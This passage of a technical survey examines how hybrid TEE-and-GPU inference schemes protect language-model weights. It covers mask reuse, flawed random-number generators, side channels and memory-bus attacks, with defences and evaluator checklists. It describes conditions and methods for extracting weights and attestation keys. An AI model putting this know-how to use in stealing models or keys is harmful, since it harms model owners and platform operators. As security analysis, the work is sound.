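At that rate, all 32 layers of the smallest model would take a little over three hours on one thread. The recovered weights are exact. The copy scored 82.34% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the same as the original. It ran at 240 tokens per second, compared with 18 for the protected system.

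The attacker must control the device, know the design and be able to choose values for the TEE to mask. Unlike ArrowRevelio and Collapse, the attack doesn't need the public model that the owner started from. It works even if the TEE itself leaks nothing, so better hardware would not help.

The attack ran against simulated versions of the protocols, and only the speed measurements used an actual enclave. Simulation is enough to show a flaw in the algebra, which does not depend on the chip. The choice of target matters more. The attack was tested on a system like TransLinkGuard with a stock of ten masks, and Saini and colleagues argue that TransLinkGuard would need such a stock to run at a practical speed. The result counts against any version of the system that uses such a stock, but a version with fresh masks would survive this attack, though it would be slow.

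A larger stock of masks doesn't fix the design. Even an enclave's entire 128 MB of memory would hold only about 56 masks per layer, and 56 coefficients supply 1,736 bits. In the experiments, a larger stock made the attack take proportionally longer but never made it fail. Mixing a random subset of the stock each time only increased the number of observations the attacker needed. Saini and colleagues did not test a system that detects unusual requests and slows down or stops in response, though they note that this would leave the flaw in place.

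The same shortcut undermines integrity checks. Soter and TSQP hide test vectors, whose correct results the TEE already holds, among the real activations. Both systems make each test vector by mixing vectors from a stored set (of ten in Soter), so the GPU's owner can learn to recognise the tests, answer them correctly and falsify everything else. SLIP's check holds up better because its secret test vector never leaves Charlie, and David learns only whether his answer passed.

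Saini and colleagues say that SLIP uses the same mask-and-restore pattern, but they did not make it a case study. The protocol of Jain and colleagues resists this attack because it uses fresh masks, but an implementation that mixed stored masks to save time would not satisfy the conditions of Theorem 1.

### Why masks over ordinary decimals are not uniform

Neural networks normally compute in floating point, a format that stores a fixed number of significant digits and a scale. The one-time-mask proof doesn't work in this format, because a mask over the real numbers must have a limited range, and sums near the edge of that range reveal information about the activation. If an activation is either 0 or 3 and the mask lies between 0 and 10, any sum above 10 shows that the activation was 3.

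A wider range makes such leaks rarer, but floating-point numbers have limited precision. Reducing the statistical distance to the customary $2^{-40}$ requires a mask about a trillion times as large as the activations. A 32-bit floating-point number keeps 24 binary digits, so adding an activation to a mask that large leaves the mask unchanged, and the GPU receives no information about the activation. The 64-bit format keeps 53 digits, which leaves about 13 for the activation. A designer who uses floating point therefore has to give up either secrecy or accuracy.

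Protocols avoid this by converting to whole numbers modulo a prime $p$, which Saini and colleagues describe as standard practice. The trusted party multiplies each activation by a fixed scale and rounds the result. With a scale of 256, for example, 1.37 becomes 351 and −0.5 becomes −128, which is $p-128$ modulo $p$. Sums now wrap around, so the proof applies. The conversion also doubles the memory needed for the LLaMA-3 matrix, which occupies 112 MB in a 16-bit floating-point format.

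The masking theorem of Refael and colleagues holds for any modulus, prime or not. SLIP needs a prime modulus for its integrity check because the check's error bound relies on being able to divide by any nonzero number.

Reducing random bits modulo an odd prime can bias the masks, because the number of patterns that bits can form is never an odd prime. Suppose a programmer draws three random bits, which give a number from 0 to 7, and reduces it modulo 7. Both 0 and 7 become 0, so the mask 0 is twice as likely as any other. Discarding a 7 and drawing again removes the bias.

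The same mistake with 31 random bits and the prime $2^{31}-1$ makes 0 twice as likely as it should be. The resulting statistical distance is about $2^{-31}$ for each entry and can reach about one in 150,000 for a mask of 14,336 entries. An attacker would gain very little from this bias, but it is too large to support a claimed distance of $2^{-40}$. Few papers describe how they sample, so checking for this mistake usually requires reading the code.

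### Generators that leaked or failed

Even a uniform mask is useless if the untrusted party knows it. In hybrid inference on a user's device, the random numbers come from a chip that the adversary owns. Vendors and Linux maintainers have documented several failures of on-chip random number generation.

In June 2020 *CROSSTalk*, a paper from the VUSec security group at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, showed that many Intel processors passed the output of their hardware random-number generator through a buffer shared by all the cores. A program on one core could read numbers that a program on another core had just drawn. VUSec used this to recover an SGX enclave's private signing key after the enclave had made a single signature. RDRAND and RDSEED, the instructions that draw these numbers, are the only sources of randomness the processor offers an enclave. VUSec considered enclaves the most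 practical target, because the attacker controls the rest of the machine and can slow the enclave down.

Intel's *Special Register Buffer Data Sampling* confirms that an adversary who reads these random numbers may be able to derive encryption keys generated from them. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *SRBDS*, the attack requires no special privileges, and the affected chips include several generations from Ivy Bridge to Kaby Lake. VUSec found that Intel's higher-end server chips did not appear to be vulnerable, so the weakness mainly affected consumer machines, where hybrid inference is most attractive. Intel released a fix in microcode, the low-level software inside the processor. If an enclave had drawn its mask seed on an unpatched chip, the machine's owner could have computed every mask generated from that seed.

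An operating system usually collects unpredictability from many sources, such as the timing of disk and network events, so the failure of one source does little harm. In a confidential virtual machine, the host supplies nearly all of those events, and the host is the adversary. The guest therefore has to rely on the processor's random-number instructions, such as RDRAND, which can fail when too many programs call them at once. In early 2024, Linux developers, some of them from Intel, debated whether a hostile host could cause such failures on purpose and then predict the guest's random numbers. As a precaution, Linux now halts a confidential virtual machine on an Intel or AMD processor if the machine cannot obtain 256 bits from RDRAND when it starts.

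A check of that kind works only if the instruction reports its failures. Price (2025), in *[PATCH] x86/amd*, told the Linux developers in October 2025 that RDSEED on AMD's Zen 5 processors sometimes returned zero while signalling success. This happened more than 10% of the time when other programs kept the memory and the instruction busy. AMD confirmed the fault in the 16-bit and 32-bit forms of the instruction, found the 64-bit form unaffected, and rated the flaw high severity because a local attacker could influence the values returned. Linux adopted Price's fix on 28 October, and AMD released microcode or firmware for most of the affected chips by the end of the year.

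The damage depends on how a program uses the instruction. Jason Donenfeld, who maintains Linux's random-number generator, replied to Price that the generator was safe. It draws 768 bits from RDSEED before its first use, so even with a 10% failure rate it would have 688, far more than the 256 it needs. Donenfeld warned against calling RDSEED directly and advised programs to ask the operating system for random numbers instead. A confidential virtual machine can do this because it runs its own operating system, but an SGX enclave cannot, because its threat model treats the operating system as hostile.

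If a TEE built a 128-bit seed from four 32-bit reads and each read failed independently 10% of the time, about one seed in twenty would contain 64 random bits or fewer. An attacker making a billion billion guesses per second could find such a seed in under two minutes. Using the raw output as a mask would be worse, since about 1,400 of the 14,336 entries would be zero and the corresponding activations would go to the GPU unprotected.

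AMD suggested that, as a stopgap, software could treat every zero as a failure and try again. In the thread on Price's fix, Donenfeld doubted that this was a good idea. Rejecting zeros makes practically no difference for a seed. For masks drawn directly in 16-bit pieces, it would exclude legitimate zeros, and about one in five uniformly random masks of 14,336 entries contains at least one. The secrecy would then be far from the $2^{-40}$ standard.

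### Generators that were never meant for secrets

Researchers often write prototypes in Python, where the obvious way to get a random vector is to call a machine-learning library. The default generators in these libraries are meant for simulation and model training, which need random numbers that are fast to generate, evenly distributed and repeatable. The documentation for Python's random module and for NumPy, the standard numerical library, warns against using their generators for security.

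PyTorch and Python's random module both use the Mersenne Twister on CPUs. Its output passes most statistical tests, but anyone who sees 624 consecutive 32-bit outputs can compute all the later ones. The untrusted party in hybrid inference sees sums of masks and activations, so whenever it knows an activation, it can subtract it to get the mask. This can happen, for instance, if a prompt always starts with the same tokens and the party has a copy of the early layers. A cryptographic generator remains secure even if the party recovers some of its outputs this way.

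A simpler problem is a fixed random seed, which machine-learning code often uses so that others can reproduce an experiment. If the seed stays fixed in a product, the device generates the same masks after every restart, and anyone who reads the source code can generate them too.

Restarts can also make a good generator repeat masks. A virtual machine restored from a snapshot resumes with the generator's old state, so two copies of the same snapshot draw the same masks for different inputs. Masks can also repeat when an enclave keeps unused ones in an encrypted file on the device's disk, because the device's owner can return an older copy of the file. The enclave then reuses old masks, unless it can compare the file against a counter that the owner cannot turn back.

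### How bad a failure is for each kind of guarantee

A masking proof like SLIP's doesn't rely on a hard mathematical problem, so no such problem protects the weights if the masks are reused or predictable. If Charlie uses a mask twice, David can subtract one message from the other to get the difference between two activations. If David learns the seed, he can unmask every message he has recorded. The unmasked messages give him the equations that defeat the plain split, and about 14,000 tokens of ordinary use would supply enough of them for a matrix with 14,336 columns.

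The computational guarantees of encrypted inference do not protect against a known seed. A client that could predict the server's masks would add them to the values it decrypts to get the true activations. Yang and colleagues specify a fresh client mask for each layer's preparation, but the server's mask matters most for protecting the weights. If the server reused a mask, the client could subtract the two replies to get the weights multiplied by a matrix it chose. With enough repetitions, the client could recover the weights completely.

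The two arrangements differ mainly in who can reach the generator that protects the weights. In encrypted inference, it runs on the owner's server, and the client cannot overload it, restart it or run programs beside it. A faulty generator on the client's side endangers the client's own data. In the offloading arrangement, the weights' generator often sits inside a device that the attacker holds, and a device's owner could exploit or provoke all the hardware failures above. SLIP has the same advantage as encrypted inference if Charlie is a remote server, but loses part of it if the server is rented, because the company that owns the machine controls the host.

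Small defects do less damage than repeated or leaked masks. A slight bias weakens a statistical guarantee by a calculable amount, and a seed with 200 unpredictable bits instead of 256 is still infeasible to guess. Keeping the full information-theoretic guarantee is difficult because it requires drawing every mask directly from a physical noise source, and such sources are slow. In Price's stress tests on a Zen 5 machine, RDSEED succeeded on 3.48% of attempts with one core calling it and on 0.33% with many threads. Practical systems therefore expand a seed into masks instead.

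### What an evaluator can ask for

Testing the masks themselves settles little. Statistical tests catch gross faults, such as a stream with too many zeros, but they pass the Mersenne Twister and would pass a cryptographic generator with a seed that the attacker knows. Donenfeld made the same point about the Zen 5 fault. RDRAND runs its input through an internal generator, so if part of that input were stuck at zero, nobody looking at the output would probably notice. An evaluator therefore needs the source code and the design documents, and can ask for the following:

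- Generator: the name of the algorithm that produces the masks, which should be a standard cryptographic one such as AES in counter mode or ChaCha20, and the code that turns its bits into numbers modulo $p$.
- Random bits per mask: how many go into each one. A mixture of ten stored masks fails this question immediately.
- Seeding: where the seed comes from, how long it is, whether the system combines several sources, and what it does when one fails. On a TEE, the answer should include the microcode version, which remote attestation (a signed report from the chip on its own state) can show.
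- Mask counters: a record that ties each mask to one layer, one token and one request, and that advances before the mask leaves the trusted party. Parallel requests and retries after an error are the likeliest places for a repeat.
- Restart: a fresh seed at every start, detection of restored snapshots, and a way to reject old copies of stored masks.
- Preparation: the time and storage that the cancellation terms take, measured in the same configuration as the published speed. A system that reports fast answers from a small enclave and does not mention this cost may be reusing masks.

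## Checking for side channels and physical access

The proofs for SLIP and for encrypted inference assume that a party sees only stored data and messages. A real trusted party runs on a chip that takes time to compute, reads memory in some order, draws power, emits radio waves and sends data along wires to other chips. Anyone who measures these things has a side channel that the proofs do not cover.

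In the SLIP example, suppose the activation $(3,2)$ is the model's input, which David knows. Charlie multiplies the 3 by a secret weight, 4, and stores 12, which is 1100 in binary. If the weight were 5, Charlie would store 15, or 1111. Many chips draw slightly more power when they handle more ones, so a precise enough power measurement would distinguish the two weights, even though every message to David is still uniformly random.

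An information-theoretic proof gives no advantage here. It guarantees that unlimited computing power would not help David learn from the messages, but it does not cover measurements of power consumption, and telling 4 from 5 takes almost no computing power.

When hybrid inference runs on a user's device, a side channel on the GPU gives the attacker nothing new, because the attacker already controls the GPU and it holds only masked or disguised numbers. A side channel on the trusted party is more serious, because that party holds the secret weights, the masks and the true activations. Leaking any one of these can be enough to expose the weights, since the masks reveal the activations and the activations give the attacker the linear equations that break the plain split.

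### Architecture is not weights

Papers on side channels often use "model extraction" to mean recovering the architecture (the number, type and size of the layers). *DNN Latency Sequencing* (Park, Kong and colleagues, 2026) lists eight attacks, including its own, and six of them target only the architecture. Its own attack interrupts an Intel SGX enclave after each instruction and times that instruction. It recovered architectures with 93.6% to 97.3% accuracy, depending on the software library. The attack needed control of the operating system but no physical access.

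*TPUXtract* (Kurian, Dubey and colleagues, 2024) used electromagnetic signals from Google's Edge TPU, a small commercial AI chip, to recover the settings of every layer of a neural network with 99.91% accuracy. It did not recover any weights.

These results do not contradict a claim of weight secrecy, since most hybrid-inference papers treat the architecture as public. But they can help attackers who target the weights, because those attacks often require knowing the architecture first.

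### Weights leaking from inside an enclave

*Activation Functions Considered Harmful* (Spielman, Oswald and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates the attack closest to hybrid inference. It targets the non-linear functions, which hybrid designs keep inside the enclave. Standard code for the exponential function takes different branches for very large, very small and ordinary inputs. Someone who controls the operating system can see which memory pages the enclave touches, and so which branch it took. That gives them a rough range for the number going into a neuron, and with enough runs on different inputs they can narrow down the weights.

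The target was a regression network with 11 inputs. About 20 runs per weight recovered the whole first layer with an average error below 1%, and 55 runs gave more than five correct decimal places. Deeper layers leaked only partially and under specific conditions. The attacker needed the source code and the architecture, but not physical access or the model's output probabilities.

This network was tiny and ran entirely inside the enclave. But Spielman and colleagues found similar branches in many popular machine-learning libraries, and language models rely on softmax and other functions built on the exponential. Intel leaves it to developers to avoid memory accesses that depend on secrets. A hybrid design that calls a standard library for its non-linear steps may therefore have this leak, even if its messages are provably secure.

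*HyperTheft* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) showed that matrix multiplication can leak information about the weights, even though it reads the same addresses in the same order whatever the weights are. AMD's SEV, which protects whole virtual machines, encrypts memory so that the same value at the same address always gives the same ciphertext. The host can't read the values but can see when one repeats, and the pattern of repeats depends on the weights.

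From these patterns, a specially trained network produced weights for a substitute model. The attacker had to know only the kind of input and the kind of task, and sent no queries. One run of the victim was enough for a yes-or-no task, and tasks with more classes took one run per class. More than 8,000 sets of recovered weights reached 77% to 97% test accuracy. They are working substitutes, not the victim's own numbers, and on a balanced yes-or-no task guessing already gives 50%. Yuan and colleagues also tested TEEs that shield only slices of a network. (The same repeats can reveal a network's inputs.)

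Vendors have closed some of these routes. According to Park and colleagues, a microcode patch can block HyperTheft's method of reading AMD's ciphertexts. An earlier attack recovered the parameters of ReLU networks in SGX by reading the processor's own power meter, and Intel now obscures those readings when SGX is on.

### Weights leaking from a chip on the attacker's desk

An attacker with physical access can measure the chip directly. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Embedded Neural Networks* (2021), a survey, traces such attacks back to small microcontrollers. In 2019, Batina and colleagues used electromagnetic signals from these devices to recover the layers and weights of simple networks, with errors in the third decimal place.

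GPUs are noisier, because thousands of operations overlap. In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023) nevertheless recovered weights from two models of Nvidia's Jetson, a small computer for robots and cameras. They knew the architecture and placed a probe on the opened device. On the older model, recording took ten days, and each weight then took about six minutes to work out. At that rate, a million weights would take one machine more than 11 years, though the work is easy to split among many machines. Nvidia acknowledged the findings and advised users to prevent physical access.

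In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) attacked the specialised matrix units that language models use. They recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a two-layer network, with far fewer recordings than BarraCUDA needed. In a part they call exploratory, they pointed an antenna at a desktop RTX 4090 running Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model. The signal depended on the weights, and they could still detect some leakage from a metre away through glass.

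Two older attacks avoided measuring weights one at a time. *Hermes Attack* (2020) rebuilt whole models from traffic between a computer's processor and its GPU. *DeepSteal* (2021) used faults in memory chips to learn some of the weights' bits, then trained a substitute model to fill in the rest.

| Attack | Channel and hardware | Attacker's access | Weights recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spielman and colleagues | Memory accesses, Intel SGX | Control of the operating system | First layer of a small network, nearly exact |
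| Yuan and colleagues | Repeated ciphertexts, AMD SEV | Control of the host | None exactly, but a working substitute |
| BarraCUDA, by Horvath and colleagues | Electromagnetic signals, Nvidia Jetson | Probe on the opened device | Weights of convolutional and dense layers |
| Kraken, by Horvath and colleagues | Electromagnetic signals, Nvidia Jetson | Probe on the opened device | First of two layers, complete |
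| *Hermes Attack* | Bus traffic, three Nvidia GPU platforms | Connection to the bus | Whole models, as accurate as the originals |
| *DeepSteal* | Memory faults | Program on the same machine | Some bits, plus a trained substitute |

### How far weight recovery scales

Apart from the attack on bus traffic, none of these recovered a large trained model in full. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, from November 2026, explains why power analysis struggles. It simulated an attacker with perfect, noise-free measurements and counted how many were needed for a copy as accurate as the original:

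| Target | Measurements needed |
|---|---|
| AES encryption key | Fewer than 10 |
| Simple image network, 8 layers | 5,000 |
| VGG-11, 11 layers | 20,000 |
| ResNet-18, 21 layers | More than 200,000 |

The number of measurements needed grows exponentially with depth, while the number of weights has little effect. One cause is that activations vary less in deeper layers, which gives the attacker less to compare. Another is rounding. In 16-bit floating point, the numbers between 8 and 16 are 1/128 apart, so adding either 0.001 or 0.003 to a running total of 8 leaves it at 8, and the attacker cannot tell from the total which was added. With realistic noise, the first layer alone took more than ten million measurements.

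This is reassuring for an owner who runs a whole model on protected hardware, but much less so for the owner of a hybrid system. The masked designs compute in whole numbers modulo a prime, so rounding no longer hides small differences. The trusted party's secrets are also shorter than the model. In SLIP, Charlie keeps only a small part of each split matrix. If he generates his masks from a seed, an attacker may need only that seed, which is as short as a cipher key, so the difficulty of reading out billions of weights doesn't protect it. The simulated attacker recovered a cipher key in fewer than ten measurements, though a real attack would be harder because engineers have spent decades hardening cipher chips against such measurements.

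### The attacks on the memory bus

A server keeps most of its data in memory modules outside the processor, and a TEE encrypts what it stores there. In 2025, researchers demonstrated three attacks that get around this encryption using a small circuit board placed between a memory module and its socket.

The WireTap attack, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, recorded the traffic of DDR4, an older memory type. SecurityWeek reports that it extracted an SGX attestation key from a machine in fully trusted status, which took under 45 minutes according to SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*. The Battering RAM attack, developed by researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, used a device that cost less than 50 euros, according to KU Leuven. The attack redirects memory accesses as well as observing them, and could read and write SGX's protected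 memory at will.

*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) extended the attack to the newer DDR5 memory, and with it to Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, the TEEs behind today's confidential virtual machines. The equipment cost under $1,000, compared with an earlier estimate of about $170,000. The attacker also has to control the machine's operating system.

All three attacks exploit a tradeoff in the encryption. Earlier SGX chips for PCs never encrypted a value the same way twice, but could protect only 512 MB. To protect a terabyte, Intel switched to deterministic encryption, which has the same weakness that HyperTheft exploited on AMD's chips.

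These attacks stole keys rather than weights, which may be worse for a model's owner. Before sending weights to a remote machine, the owner asks for attestation that a genuine TEE is running the right software. Someone with a stolen attestation key can sign a false report. Chuang and colleagues did this to pass Nvidia's attestation while running GPU workloads without a TEE. An owner who trusted such a report would send the whole model to an ordinary computer. SLIP has the same weakness if Charlie is a TEE, because someone has to deliver Charlie's part of the weights to it.

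The vendors do not dispute the findings. Intel (2025) wrote that when an attacker has physical access, its memory encryption gives limited confidentiality and no protection against tampering or replayed data, and that it would not register the flaws as vulnerabilities. It recommends a stronger integrity mode available on recent server chips against attacks like Battering RAM. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) keeps that position for DDR5 machines. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) also puts physical attacks outside SEV-SNP's threat model and announces no fix, and AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* takes the same position on redirected memory. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that a microcode update cannot change the memory encryption, so machines already sold will keep the weakness.

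Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026) built TDXRay, a software attack that needs no extra hardware. It lets a malicious host track which 64-byte blocks of memory a TDX virtual machine accesses, and it worked on all three generations of Intel server chips they tested. They used it to reconstruct users' prompts from the table lookups that turn text into tokens, but did not recover weights. Intel's threat model also excludes this kind of leak.

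### What confidential GPUs add

An owner can avoid splitting the model by running all of it on a GPU with confidential computing. The processor's TEE and the GPU then form one protected zone. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the links between processor and GPU and between GPUs carry only encrypted data on Nvidia's Blackwell generation, and the GPU releases its session keys only after attestation succeeds. Encrypting the link blocks the route the 2020 bus attack used.

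Whether the GPU encrypts its own memory is less clear. *CloakLM* (2026) describes weights on the Hopper and Blackwell generations as plaintext, protected by rules about which programs may read them. *Confidential LLM Inference* reports the same for Hopper's H100 but predicts that Blackwell's B100 will encrypt its memory. That paper came out before the B100's protected mode was available to test. An owner who needs to know can ask Nvidia about the exact chip model.

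The memory sits in the same package as the GPU, so reading it directly means opening the package. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) reports that Nvidia's threat model excludes this and inherits the assumptions of the processor's TEE. Those inherited assumptions are the weaker point in practice, since the forged Nvidia attestation began with a key stolen from an Intel processor. Encrypting the links also does not block the electromagnetic signals that Kraken measured, although nobody has shown that an attacker can recover a large model from them.

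Confidential GPUs therefore protect weights well from a cloud provider's software and ordinary staff, but less well from someone who can open the server. Irregular, a security company that wrote a white paper on such systems with Anthropic, presents confidential computing as one part of a security system for weights. The company notes that a RAND report strongly recommends confidential computing for models that need protection against nation-states.

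*When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026) cites a 22% slowdown for on-device inference inside CCA, Arm's newer TEE. The survey also notes that nobody has systematically studied the side channels of a transformer running in a TEE, such as the memory accesses that accompany each generated token.

### The attacker that the papers leave out

Most hybrid-inference papers assume that the TEE leaks nothing. Saini and colleagues treat it as "free from physical or hardware side-channel attacks", and Zhou and colleagues put such attacks out of scope.

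Excluding side channels and physical access makes an attack like that of Saini and colleagues more convincing, because better hardware would not stop it. For a defence, the same assumption leaves out many of the real threats. Zhou and colleagues both attack and defend, so the assumption makes their attack on older schemes more convincing and their own scheme less convincing.

The assumption is hardest to accept for a model on a user's device, because the adversary owns the device and can open the case, attach probes and take as many months as the attack needs. Refael and colleagues give David unlimited physical access to his machine, and if Charlie is an enclave in that machine, David has the same access to Charlie. Intel and AMD decline to promise that their server chips will protect against such an attacker.

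A remote Charlie avoids the problem but adds a network delay at every split matrix. Encrypted inference on the owner's own server also avoids it. An attacker can't put a probe on a machine in the owner's building and can observe only how long it takes to answer.

### What the defences cover and cost

Constant-time code performs the same operations in the same order whatever the secret values are. A ReLU written this way computes both possible results and selects one arithmetically, without branching. This stops attacks like the one by Spielman and colleagues, who want machine-learning libraries vetted as cryptographic ones are. It adds modest overhead, because matrix multiplication already works this way and the non-linear steps are a small part of the arithmetic. But a compiler can reintroduce a branch, so someone has to check the compiled program as well as the source code.

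Constant-time code can still leak the values it processes through encrypted memory and power draw. Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from a constant-time routine in OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, by observing encrypted memory. In the example of 12 and 15, the two multiplications can take exactly the same time but draw different amounts of power.

Some programs have to look up table entries at addresses that depend on secrets. The simplest way to hide which entry a program uses is to read the whole table every time, which is slow for a large table. Hornetz and colleagues built a faster lookup for Llama 3.2's 128,000 tokens whose memory accesses look the same for every input, and found the slowdown acceptable because inference takes much longer than tokenisation. Their lookup protects prompts, and weights need similar protection only where the secret part of a model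 affects which addresses the program reads.

Against power and electromagnetic measurements, the usual defence is masking inside the chip. The chip splits every secret value into random shares and never handles the value whole. This differs from SLIP's masking, which protects activations on their way to David, while Charlie still computes with the true ones. If Charlie split both a weight and an activation into two shares, one multiplication would become four:

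$$(w_1+w_2)(a_1+a_2)=w_1a_1+w_1a_2+w_2a_1+w_2a_2.$$

Charlie would also need fresh random numbers to combine the products safely, and the non-linear steps would take even more computation. SLIP is meant to keep Charlie's work small, so this would undo part of the saving. An attacker can still defeat the masking by combining several measurements, though this takes more recordings. On microcontrollers, masking takes too much computation to be practical, according to a survey that Tsiatsikas and colleagues summarise. These devices can still use less demanding measures such as secure boot, which lets a device start only approved software, but such measures do not hide power draw.

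Physical security covers the most channels at once. An owner can accept only machines in known data centres, or only specific processors whose location someone has verified. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain networks that rely on TEEs are adopting both approaches, and Intel suggests that platform owners use attestation certificates to show which machines they control. However, the owner then has to trust whoever runs the data centre, which a TEE was supposed to make unnecessary, and the approach rules out users' own devices.

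### Writing the leak into the definition

A proof can also include side channels if the definition of security does. The designer writes down a leakage function $\mathcal{L}$, which lists everything the hardware may give away, and hands its value to the simulator. For SLIP, the requirement would become

$$(\text{View},\ \text{Trace})\ \approx\ \text{Sim}\big(x,\;y,\;W^{\mathcal{D}},\;\mathcal{L}(W^{\mathcal{C}},x)\big).$$

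Here $x$ and $y$ are the model's input and output, and the trace is everything David can measure, such as the time each step takes. If a simulator can fake the messages and the trace together, David learns nothing beyond the permitted information and $\mathcal{L}$.

Suppose Charlie's ReLU takes slightly longer for positive numbers. The running time then shows how many entries of each layer are positive, so $\mathcal{L}$ has to include those counts. In the example layer, whose result is $(19,21)$, the count is 2. With constant-time code, $\mathcal{L}$ could shrink to the matrix sizes, which David already knows, and the definition would be as strong as the original for that channel.

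A theorem of this form can be true and still not protect the weights. Even counts of positive entries could be dangerous, since the attack on SGX used only which branch the code took in each run and recovered the weights to five decimal places after many runs. The owner therefore has to show that an attacker who sees $\mathcal{L}$ over any number of runs does no better than one who only sends queries. The same question arises for $W^{\mathcal{D}}$ in a safe decomposition.

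The other difficulty is showing that the hardware leaks no more than $\mathcal{L}$. If $\mathcal{L}$ counts only timing and memory addresses, an ordinary matrix multiplication leaks nothing about its weights, yet HyperTheft obtained a working model from one by observing repeated ciphertexts. Whether the hardware leaks more than $\mathcal{L}$ depends on the particular chip, so it has to be measured and cannot be proved.

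The definition adds no computation to the protocol, and it mainly helps readers see which channels the designer considered. Yang and colleagues do a small part of this by declaring message timing public. The definitions behind SLIP, EncFormer and Amulet include no such function for the trusted party's hardware, so their theorems hold only for a trusted party that emits nothing but its messages.
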